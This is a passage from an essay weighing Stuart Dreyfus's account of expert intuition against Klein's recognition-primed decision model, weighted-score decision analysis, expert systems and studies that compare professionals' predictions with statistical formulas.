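Stuart Dreyfus later argued in *System 0* (2014) that RPD wrongly explains how experience produces skill. He wrote this alone, seventeen years after Hubert's chapter, so it doesn't show what Hubert thought of RPD in 1997.

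Stuart grouped RPD with theories in which an expert recalls something such as a similar past situation, or a blend of several, together with the action that worked. In his view, these theories rely on declarative memory, the memory for facts and events. Many psychologists distinguish a fast, associative System 1 from a slow, reasoning System 2, and Stuart placed RPD's kind of recognition in System 1. He argued that practised skill comes from procedural memory, a more basic system that he called System 0. As a person gains experience, the connections between brain cells gradually change until a situation leads directly to an action, without the expert having to retrieve anything.

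Stuart drew some of his evidence from patients. People with amnesia who had no working declarative memory kept their skills and could even learn new ones, such as quickly reading mirror-reversed text, without remembering the practice. People with Parkinson's disease, which affects the procedural system, lost skills while their declarative memory stayed intact. These findings suggest that the two kinds of memory can work separately. He also cited a brain-imaging study of people who learned a simplified form of shogi, or Japanese chess, over 15 weeks. When they chose moves quickly in unfamiliar positions, areas associated with the procedural system became more active as training went on.

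A system like this has to learn which of many actions led to a good result. Stuart thought the brain might do something similar to temporal-difference learning, a method for training computers that Richard Sutton published in 1988. A program using the method learned backgammon by playing against itself and became as good as the world's best players. The method has two parts: an "actor" that selects actions and a "critic" that estimates the total reward still to come. After each step, the program calculates an error:

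error = estimate before the step − (reward during the step + estimate after the step)

Suppose a baseball outfielder is learning to catch, and the only reward is 1 for ending up near the ball. Suppose also that the critic's estimate is 0.6 for his current position and 0.8 for the position one step to the left. The step itself earns nothing, so when he takes it the error is 0.6 − (0 + 0.8) = −0.2. In Stuart's version of the formula, a negative error means that things went better than expected. (Most textbooks subtract the other way round, which would give +0.2.) The program then raises its estimate for the earlier position, perhaps to 0.62, and makes the actor more likely to take the same step there again. With practice the errors shrink towards zero. The fielder never has to calculate where the ball will land. Stuart thought that dopamine provides the reward signal in the brain.

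Stuart Dreyfus admitted that he and his brother Hubert had once held a view like the one he was criticising. In the 1986 edition of *Mind over Machine*, they had explained expertise as pattern recognition, much as the psychologist Herbert Simon did. Unlike Simon, they insisted that an expert detects the most similar remembered situation as a whole. Then they learned that an artificial neural network could turn a situation directly into a response, and in the 1988 paperback they replaced "pattern recognition" with "discrimination and association". In 2000 the publisher mistakenly reprinted the 1986 text, and the brothers didn't get this corrected until 2010. So Hubert had given up the term "pattern recognition" well before he wrote the 1997 chapter, though this doesn't establish that he objected to Klein's model.

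### Does System 0 explain fire commanders?

Stuart's description of RPD is only partly fair. Klein's team did write about prototypes in memory, and ShadowBox Training still describes experts as recalling similar past experiences. But in *Insight*, Klein (2011) said that intuition comes from tacit knowledge and doesn't involve "declarative knowledge about facts". He also contrasted tacit knowledge with explicit facts and rules in an interview with the journalist Bruce Bower. According to *Recognition-Primed Decision Model*, a page on Klein's website, the model's most critical claim is that people can use experience to come up with a plausible option first, which could be true whichever memory system supplies the option.

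Stuart counted experienced fire commanders among his intuitive experts, but he cited no studies of their brains. Mirror reading and simplified shogi are narrow tasks that people can practise many times with quick feedback. Commanders face major fires less often and rarely find out what another plan would have achieved. Stuart limited his claim to situations people have met often and with feedback. Those may include many routine decisions within a fire, such as judging whether a roof feels spongy, but are less likely to include a whole unusual incident.

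Activity in procedural brain areas also does not rule out a role for declarative memory. At one apartment fire, an officer noticed a billboard near the burning roof, remembered another billboard that had fallen, and ordered the crowd back. But officers recalled a particular event like this at only three of the 156 decision points.

The imagined run-through is harder for Stuart to explain. The learning he described is "model-free", meaning the learner doesn't need to represent how actions change the situation. He speculated that people can also learn in this way to predict how a situation will develop. But the officer who lifted the driver out of the car had apparently only discussed that manoeuvre before, so he had no feedback to learn from. Stuart did allow for slower thinking in new situations, and the run-through could be an example of it. System 0 would then explain how a first option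 comes to mind, and Klein's account of how experts test it could stay as it is.

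## Does the criticism of decision-analytic models hold?

Suppose a company must choose between two sites for a warehouse. It scores each site out of 100 on cost, speed of delivery and reliability. Higher scores are better, so a cheaper site scores higher on cost. Scoring options this way is standard in decision analysis.

| Site | Cost | Speed | Reliability | Total with weights 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | Total with weights 0.4, 0.4, 0.2 |
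|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 40 | 50 | 62 | 58 |
| B | 50 | 70 | 70 | 60 | 62 |

The analyst multiplies each score by its criterion's weight and adds the results. With the first set of weights, site A gets (0.5 × 80) + (0.3 × 40) + (0.2 × 50) = 62 and beats site B by two points. If the company moves a tenth of the total weight from cost to speed, site B wins by four points.

Nobody disputes the arithmetic, but the inputs are matters of judgement. Someone decided that these three criteria matter, that, say, room to expand doesn't, and that site B deserves 70 for reliability. The weights usually come from questioning the decision-maker. In the 1993 collection by Klein and colleagues, the psychologist Michael Doherty described a common procedure in which the decision-maker ranks the criteria, gives the least important one 10 points, and gives the others points in proportion. A manager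 who gives reliability 10, speed 15 and cost 25 gets the first set of weights. One who gives speed and cost 20 each gets the second set, which favours the other site. Few managers could be sure which of those answers was right. An analyst would try different weights and report the useful finding that the choice depends on how the company trades cost against speed.

If the outcomes are uncertain, the decision-maker also has to supply an estimated probability for each one. The analyst then multiplies each outcome's value by its probability and adds up the products for each option.

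### Stuart Dreyfus's argument

Stuart Dreyfus argued in *Formal Models vs. Human Situational Understanding* that experts don't have such numbers to give. He was criticising his own profession, and replying to the decision analyst Ronald Howard, who had attacked an unpublished manuscript of his. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Beginners combine separate facts by rules.
2. With experience, they come to recognise whole situations, and a response comes to mind.
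3. Experts can't report what they have learned in this way. Stuart thought the brain stores whole states, not lists of facts. He granted that experts might be using unconscious rules, but a modeller couldn't get at those either.
4. A formal model consists of separate elements and rules for combining them. An expert who supplies these has to go back to thinking like a less experienced person.
5. Wherever people can measure skill objectively, as in chess, driving and card games, experienced intuition ends up beating the beginner's formal approach.

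Stuart concluded that a model imitates someone less skilled than the expert, although modellers tend to think of it as a simplified version of the expert's understanding. He wrote that the choice was "transparent and novice or mysterious and expert". A model built only from objective data would perform like a novice, and one that included as many factors as possible would perform like an advanced beginner. At best, a model would be competent.

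Dreyfus was especially suspicious of the weights in decision-analytic models. He thought experienced managers choose first and then find weights that justify the choice. In his view, they do this to relieve the anxiety of relying on intuition in a culture that admires detached analysis, and are seldom being dishonest.

He had similar doubts about probabilities. Experience had taught him not to trust BART, the San Francisco area's rail system, but he couldn't say what fraction of his trips had gone wrong. Planning several decisions ahead makes the problem worse, because the expert has to say what they would do in a future the model describes only in outline. An experienced driver reacts well on a real wet road, but can't accurately work out that reaction from a list of speed, visibility and road conditions.

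These are good reasons to think that an expert's numbers are a poor record of what the expert knows, but they don't show that the expert would choose better than the model. To argue that, Stuart had to extend his fifth point from chess and driving to management, where it is hard to tell skill from luck. He admitted this difficulty and simply assumed that experience, together with talent, makes better managers. He wrote that his conclusions about models would be unjustified if the most admired managers were only the luckiest.

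### When did he think managers should use models?

Stuart accepted models for well-defined technical problems, such as blending petroleum, and for routine decisions about spare parts or replacing equipment. He thought an expert could do better even on the routine decisions, but a model would free people for more important work. Models could help inexperienced managers, and anyone facing a situation so new that nobody was an expert in it. They could also help when several advisers each understood only part of a problem.

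For familiar but unstructured problems, however, Stuart said that no expert should accept a model's conclusions if they contradict the expert's own intuition. An expert torn between two equally attractive options should look for more information and consult trusted advisers. He thought that tossing a coin would be as reliable as using a formal model and would cost less.

The boundary between using and abusing models therefore depends on the manager's own sense of being familiar with the situation and understanding it. Stuart acknowledged that nobody can measure this objectively, and he told managers to rely on their "intuitive sense of self-assurance" to judge when they have enough experience to outperform a model.

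### From business models to expert systems

The brothers used much the same argument against expert systems, which are programs meant to reproduce experts' judgement using explicit rules obtained from them. In *From Socrates to Expert Systems*, Dreyfus and Dreyfus compared Edward Feigenbaum, who built such programs, to Socrates. Socrates asked the prophet Euthyphro for the rule by which he recognised piety, and got examples instead. Feigenbaum had the same trouble with experts, who would accept a rule he suggested, then add that anyone who had seen enough patients or rocks would know it wasn't true after all. He complained that knowledge then threatened to become "ten thousand special cases".

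Feigenbaum thought that experts follow rules they are no longer aware of, as people do when they tie their shoes. The Dreyfus brothers thought expertise was knowledge of special cases. In their view, an expert pressed for rules will recall the ones taught in school, which experts no longer use. A program can apply those rules faster and more accurately than a beginner, but it will be competent at best. One of their examples was Arthur Samuel's checkers program, which used rules he had collected from masters. It once beat a state champion, who then defeated it in six games by mail.

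Experts can sometimes offer more than schoolbook rules, though, if asked in the right way. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) describes nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit who could spot life-threatening infections before blood tests came back positive, but couldn't at first explain how. When researchers asked about particular cases, they uncovered cues that the nurses were using, including some that weren't yet in the medical literature and a few that were the opposite of the signs in adults. Follow-up work confirmed the findings with nurses at another hospital and produced a training programme for new nurses. But a list of cues isn't a program that performs as well as the nurses, so this doesn't refute the brothers' claim about the limits of expert systems.

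*Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues, 2026) describes a current project that tries to go further. The company Forum AI turned several hundred hours of interviews with experts into written standards for judging AI systems' answers. AI judges then applied standards of this kind to answers about the news. On neutrality, the AI judge scored 0.86 for agreement with the experts' consensus, where 1 is perfect. On the quality of sources, judges calibrated this way did much better than a leading AI model without calibration. So written standards can pass on some expertise. But the experts in the neutrality comparison were applying the same standards, so their agreement with the AI judge doesn't show how much of their unaided judgement the standards captured. The AI judge also needed its own abilities to interpret the standards.

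Those abilities bear on two different claims, one about explicit rules and one about machines in general. The brothers expected that by the end of the twentieth century researchers would give up trying to build intelligent computers from rules and features. Today's leading AI systems learn from data, and Goldfarb and colleagues call them "remarkably good at a wide range of tasks". Their success doesn't undermine the claim that rules obtained from experts can't capture expertise, because nobody built them from such rules. Cheng (2026), in *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones*, argues that language models outdo expert systems in precisely the abilities that people can't write down as readable rules. Cheng infers this from the weakness of the expert systems built so far, and better ones might be possible. Language models may also have learned rules that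 nobody wrote, a possibility that Budding (2025) examines in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*. But the success of systems that learn from data counts against any claim that machines in general can't do what experts do. Stuart's 1981 reference to the expert's "uniquely human capacities" looks much harder to defend now, and by the time of *System 0* he was using a learning program to explain human skill.

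### What is decision analysis for?

Researchers in naturalistic decision making often objected that people don't decide by adding up weighted scores. Doherty, who had taught these methods for about 20 years, agreed that the simple theory doesn't describe how people decide. But decision analysts mostly offer it as an aid, and an aid, like a calculator, can be useful without working the way people think.

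Doherty thought the decision aid would be no use to a commander at a fire but might help city officials decide where to put a fire station, because they have time to think. Much of the benefit may come before the arithmetic, when people have to state their goals, think of options and imagine the consequences. His graduate students regularly reported that they had made up their minds before they calculated anything.

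This answers the complaint that experts don't think like decision analysts, but it is a weaker answer to Stuart, who argued that breaking a problem into parts makes an expert's judgement worse. Doherty's students were probably not experts in the choices they analysed, so Stuart could have agreed that the exercise helped them. Doherty also admitted he didn't know whether decision analysis ultimately works, or how to find out. The usual evidence is that clients are satisfied, which he compared to the evidence for psychoanalysis.

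### When do formulas beat professionals?

Predictions are easier to test, because researchers can check them against what happened. In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies that compared professionals' forecasts, mostly those of clinical psychologists, with simple statistical formulas. The formulas were more accurate in almost every case. Kahneman and Klein also cite a 2000 review by William Grove and colleagues, which covered 136 studies, mostly from clinical psychology and medicine. Formulas did better in 63, professionals did better in 8, and there was no difference in the other 65. Formulas therefore did at least as well as professionals in 94% of the studies, but did better in fewer than half.

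The most awkward result for Stuart comes from a 1970 study by Lewis Goldberg. He asked 29 clinicians to judge from personality tests whether patients were psychotic or neurotic. For each clinician, he worked out the weights on the 11 test scales that best reproduced that clinician's judgements. On new cases, the resulting formulas were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they were modelled on.

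By Stuart's argument, a formula like this should be an inferior copy of the clinician. But Goldberg inferred the weights from what the clinicians did, so the clinicians never had to explain how they made their judgments. The formulas also had the advantage of always giving the same answer for the same case, while people often judge it differently on different occasions.

However, these contests favour the formulas. Recht (2025), in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*, points out that Meehl's problems have few possible outcomes and use machine-readable data. Under those conditions, he argues, statistical rules are more accurate "almost by definition". Stuart had already conceded clearly defined problems to the modellers. He was concerned with situations where people have to work out which facts matter, and there is little for an expert to notice in a page of test scores.

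The results also don't transfer easily to the warehouse. Kahneman and Klein say that a good formula needs the right variables, a measurable outcome, many similar cases, conditions that are unlikely to change, and enough benefit to justify the cost. A lender deciding on personal loans can meet these requirements. A company choosing a warehouse site probably has no record of how hundreds of similar sites turned out, so its weights come from somebody's opinion. The research is much better evidence for statistical formulas than for scores weighted by opinion.

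### Can experts tell when to trust themselves?

Daniel Kahneman and Klein expected to disagree about intuition, since Kahneman had spent much of his career showing how it goes wrong and Klein had spent much of his showing how well it can work. But they mostly agreed. They concluded that an expert's intuition deserves trust if the environment is regular enough to provide reliable cues and the expert has had a chance to learn them through long practice with quick, clear feedback. A fire commander judging whether a building is about to collapse is likely to meet both conditions. A trader picking stocks is unlikely to, because the price of a stock already reflects any public information that would predict it.

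Experience sometimes misleads people. Kahneman and Klein describe an early twentieth-century physician who often sensed which patients on his ward were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues and didn't wash his hands between patients, so he was giving them the disease. He would have passed Stuart's test, because the situation was familiar, his predictions kept coming true, and he had good reason to feel confident.

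Kahneman and Klein hold that confidence is an unreliable sign that an intuition is right. People tend to feel confident when their information fits together, even if it is flimsy. Kahneman learned this in the Israeli army, where he assessed candidates for officer training and felt he could tell how each would do. Results from the training school showed that his assessments were almost worthless, but he still felt confident when making them.

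So Stuart was wrong to let managers' self-assurance decide when they should overrule a model. His appeal to familiarity is partly right. Kahneman and Klein think that real experts can often recognise when a situation is abnormal, so an expert's sense that something is unfamiliar is a good reason to be careful. But a feeling of familiarity alone doesn't justify trusting an intuition. The manager also has to ask whether earlier decisions of this kind produced clear results soon enough to learn from.

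Several of the decisions Stuart discussed do badly on this test. Companies don't often diversify or expand a plant, the results can take years, and many other things affect them. His case was stronger for everyday decisions, such as how a salesperson should divide the day. In *System 0*, he later limited his claim to situations that people meet often and get feedback on, which is close to Kahneman and Klein's view.

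### What do recent comparisons show?

Recent studies broadly fit the idea that feedback matters. *Assessing Risk of Early ICU Admission or Death at Emergency Department Triage* (Bonadia, Cacciamani Fanelli and colleagues, 2026) compared nurses' urgency ratings with five formulas based on vital signs, using records of 361,927 emergency visits to a Rome hospital. The outcome was death or admission to intensive care within 24 hours. The main measure was roughly the chance that a patient with this outcome had received a higher risk rating than a patient without it, so guessing would score 0.5. The nurses scored 0.872, effectively tied with the best formula at 0.875, and the other four formulas did worse than the nurses. Bonadia and colleagues suggest that triage is a good place to learn because nurses see many similar cases and get rapid feedback.

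The nurses did best at predicting who would enter intensive care, but four of the five formulas predicted death better than they did. A nurse's rating may help to get a patient into intensive care, which would make the nurses look more accurate than they were. Bonadia and colleagues also suggest that nurses look for patients whom urgent treatment could help, and these aren't always the patients most likely to die.

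*Predictive accuracy of surgeon gestalt for adverse postoperative outcomes* (Yang, Mullan and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 34 studies. Nine compared surgeons' predictions of death with scoring tools, and in each of them at least one tool distinguished high-risk from low-risk patients better than the surgeons did. The average advantage on this measure was only 0.05, and some researchers had tested a tool on the same patients they used to develop it. Senior surgeons predicted better than trainees in three of four studies and worse in the fourth. Surgeons in the fourth study learned how their patients had fared and received feedback, and their score rose from 0.78 to 0.90 on a second set of patients. This is only one study, but it suggests that years of experience may help surgeons less than finding out whether their predictions were right.

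Jury consultants predicted jurors' leanings less accurately than computer models did in *Predicting Juror Predisposition Using Machine Learning* (Murthy, Krishnamaneni and colleagues, 2026). Three consultants used questionnaires to predict which side mock jurors would favour in a wrongful dismissal case. The consultants' majority vote was right for 69.3% of 137 jurors, while two models were right for 81.8% and 79.6%. The models had learned from the verdicts of 273 other jurors in the same case. The consultants had no such feedback, and they couldn't question the jurors or watch them answer.

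These studies all test predictions, not whether a weighted-score model leads to better choices, so Doherty's doubt about decision analysis remains. But they are relevant to Stuart's advice that experts should reject a model that contradicts their intuition. Yang and colleagues found five studies that combined surgeons' judgements with a scoring tool. On average, the combination scored 0.07 higher than the surgeons alone and 0.04 higher than the tool alone. In another study, surgeons made better predictions after seeing a tool's estimate, although the tool alone was still more accurate. These gains are small, but they suggest that a surgeon who disagrees with a tool should look at the patient again. That would be deliberation in the brothers' sense, since the surgeon would be using the tool to test an intuition.
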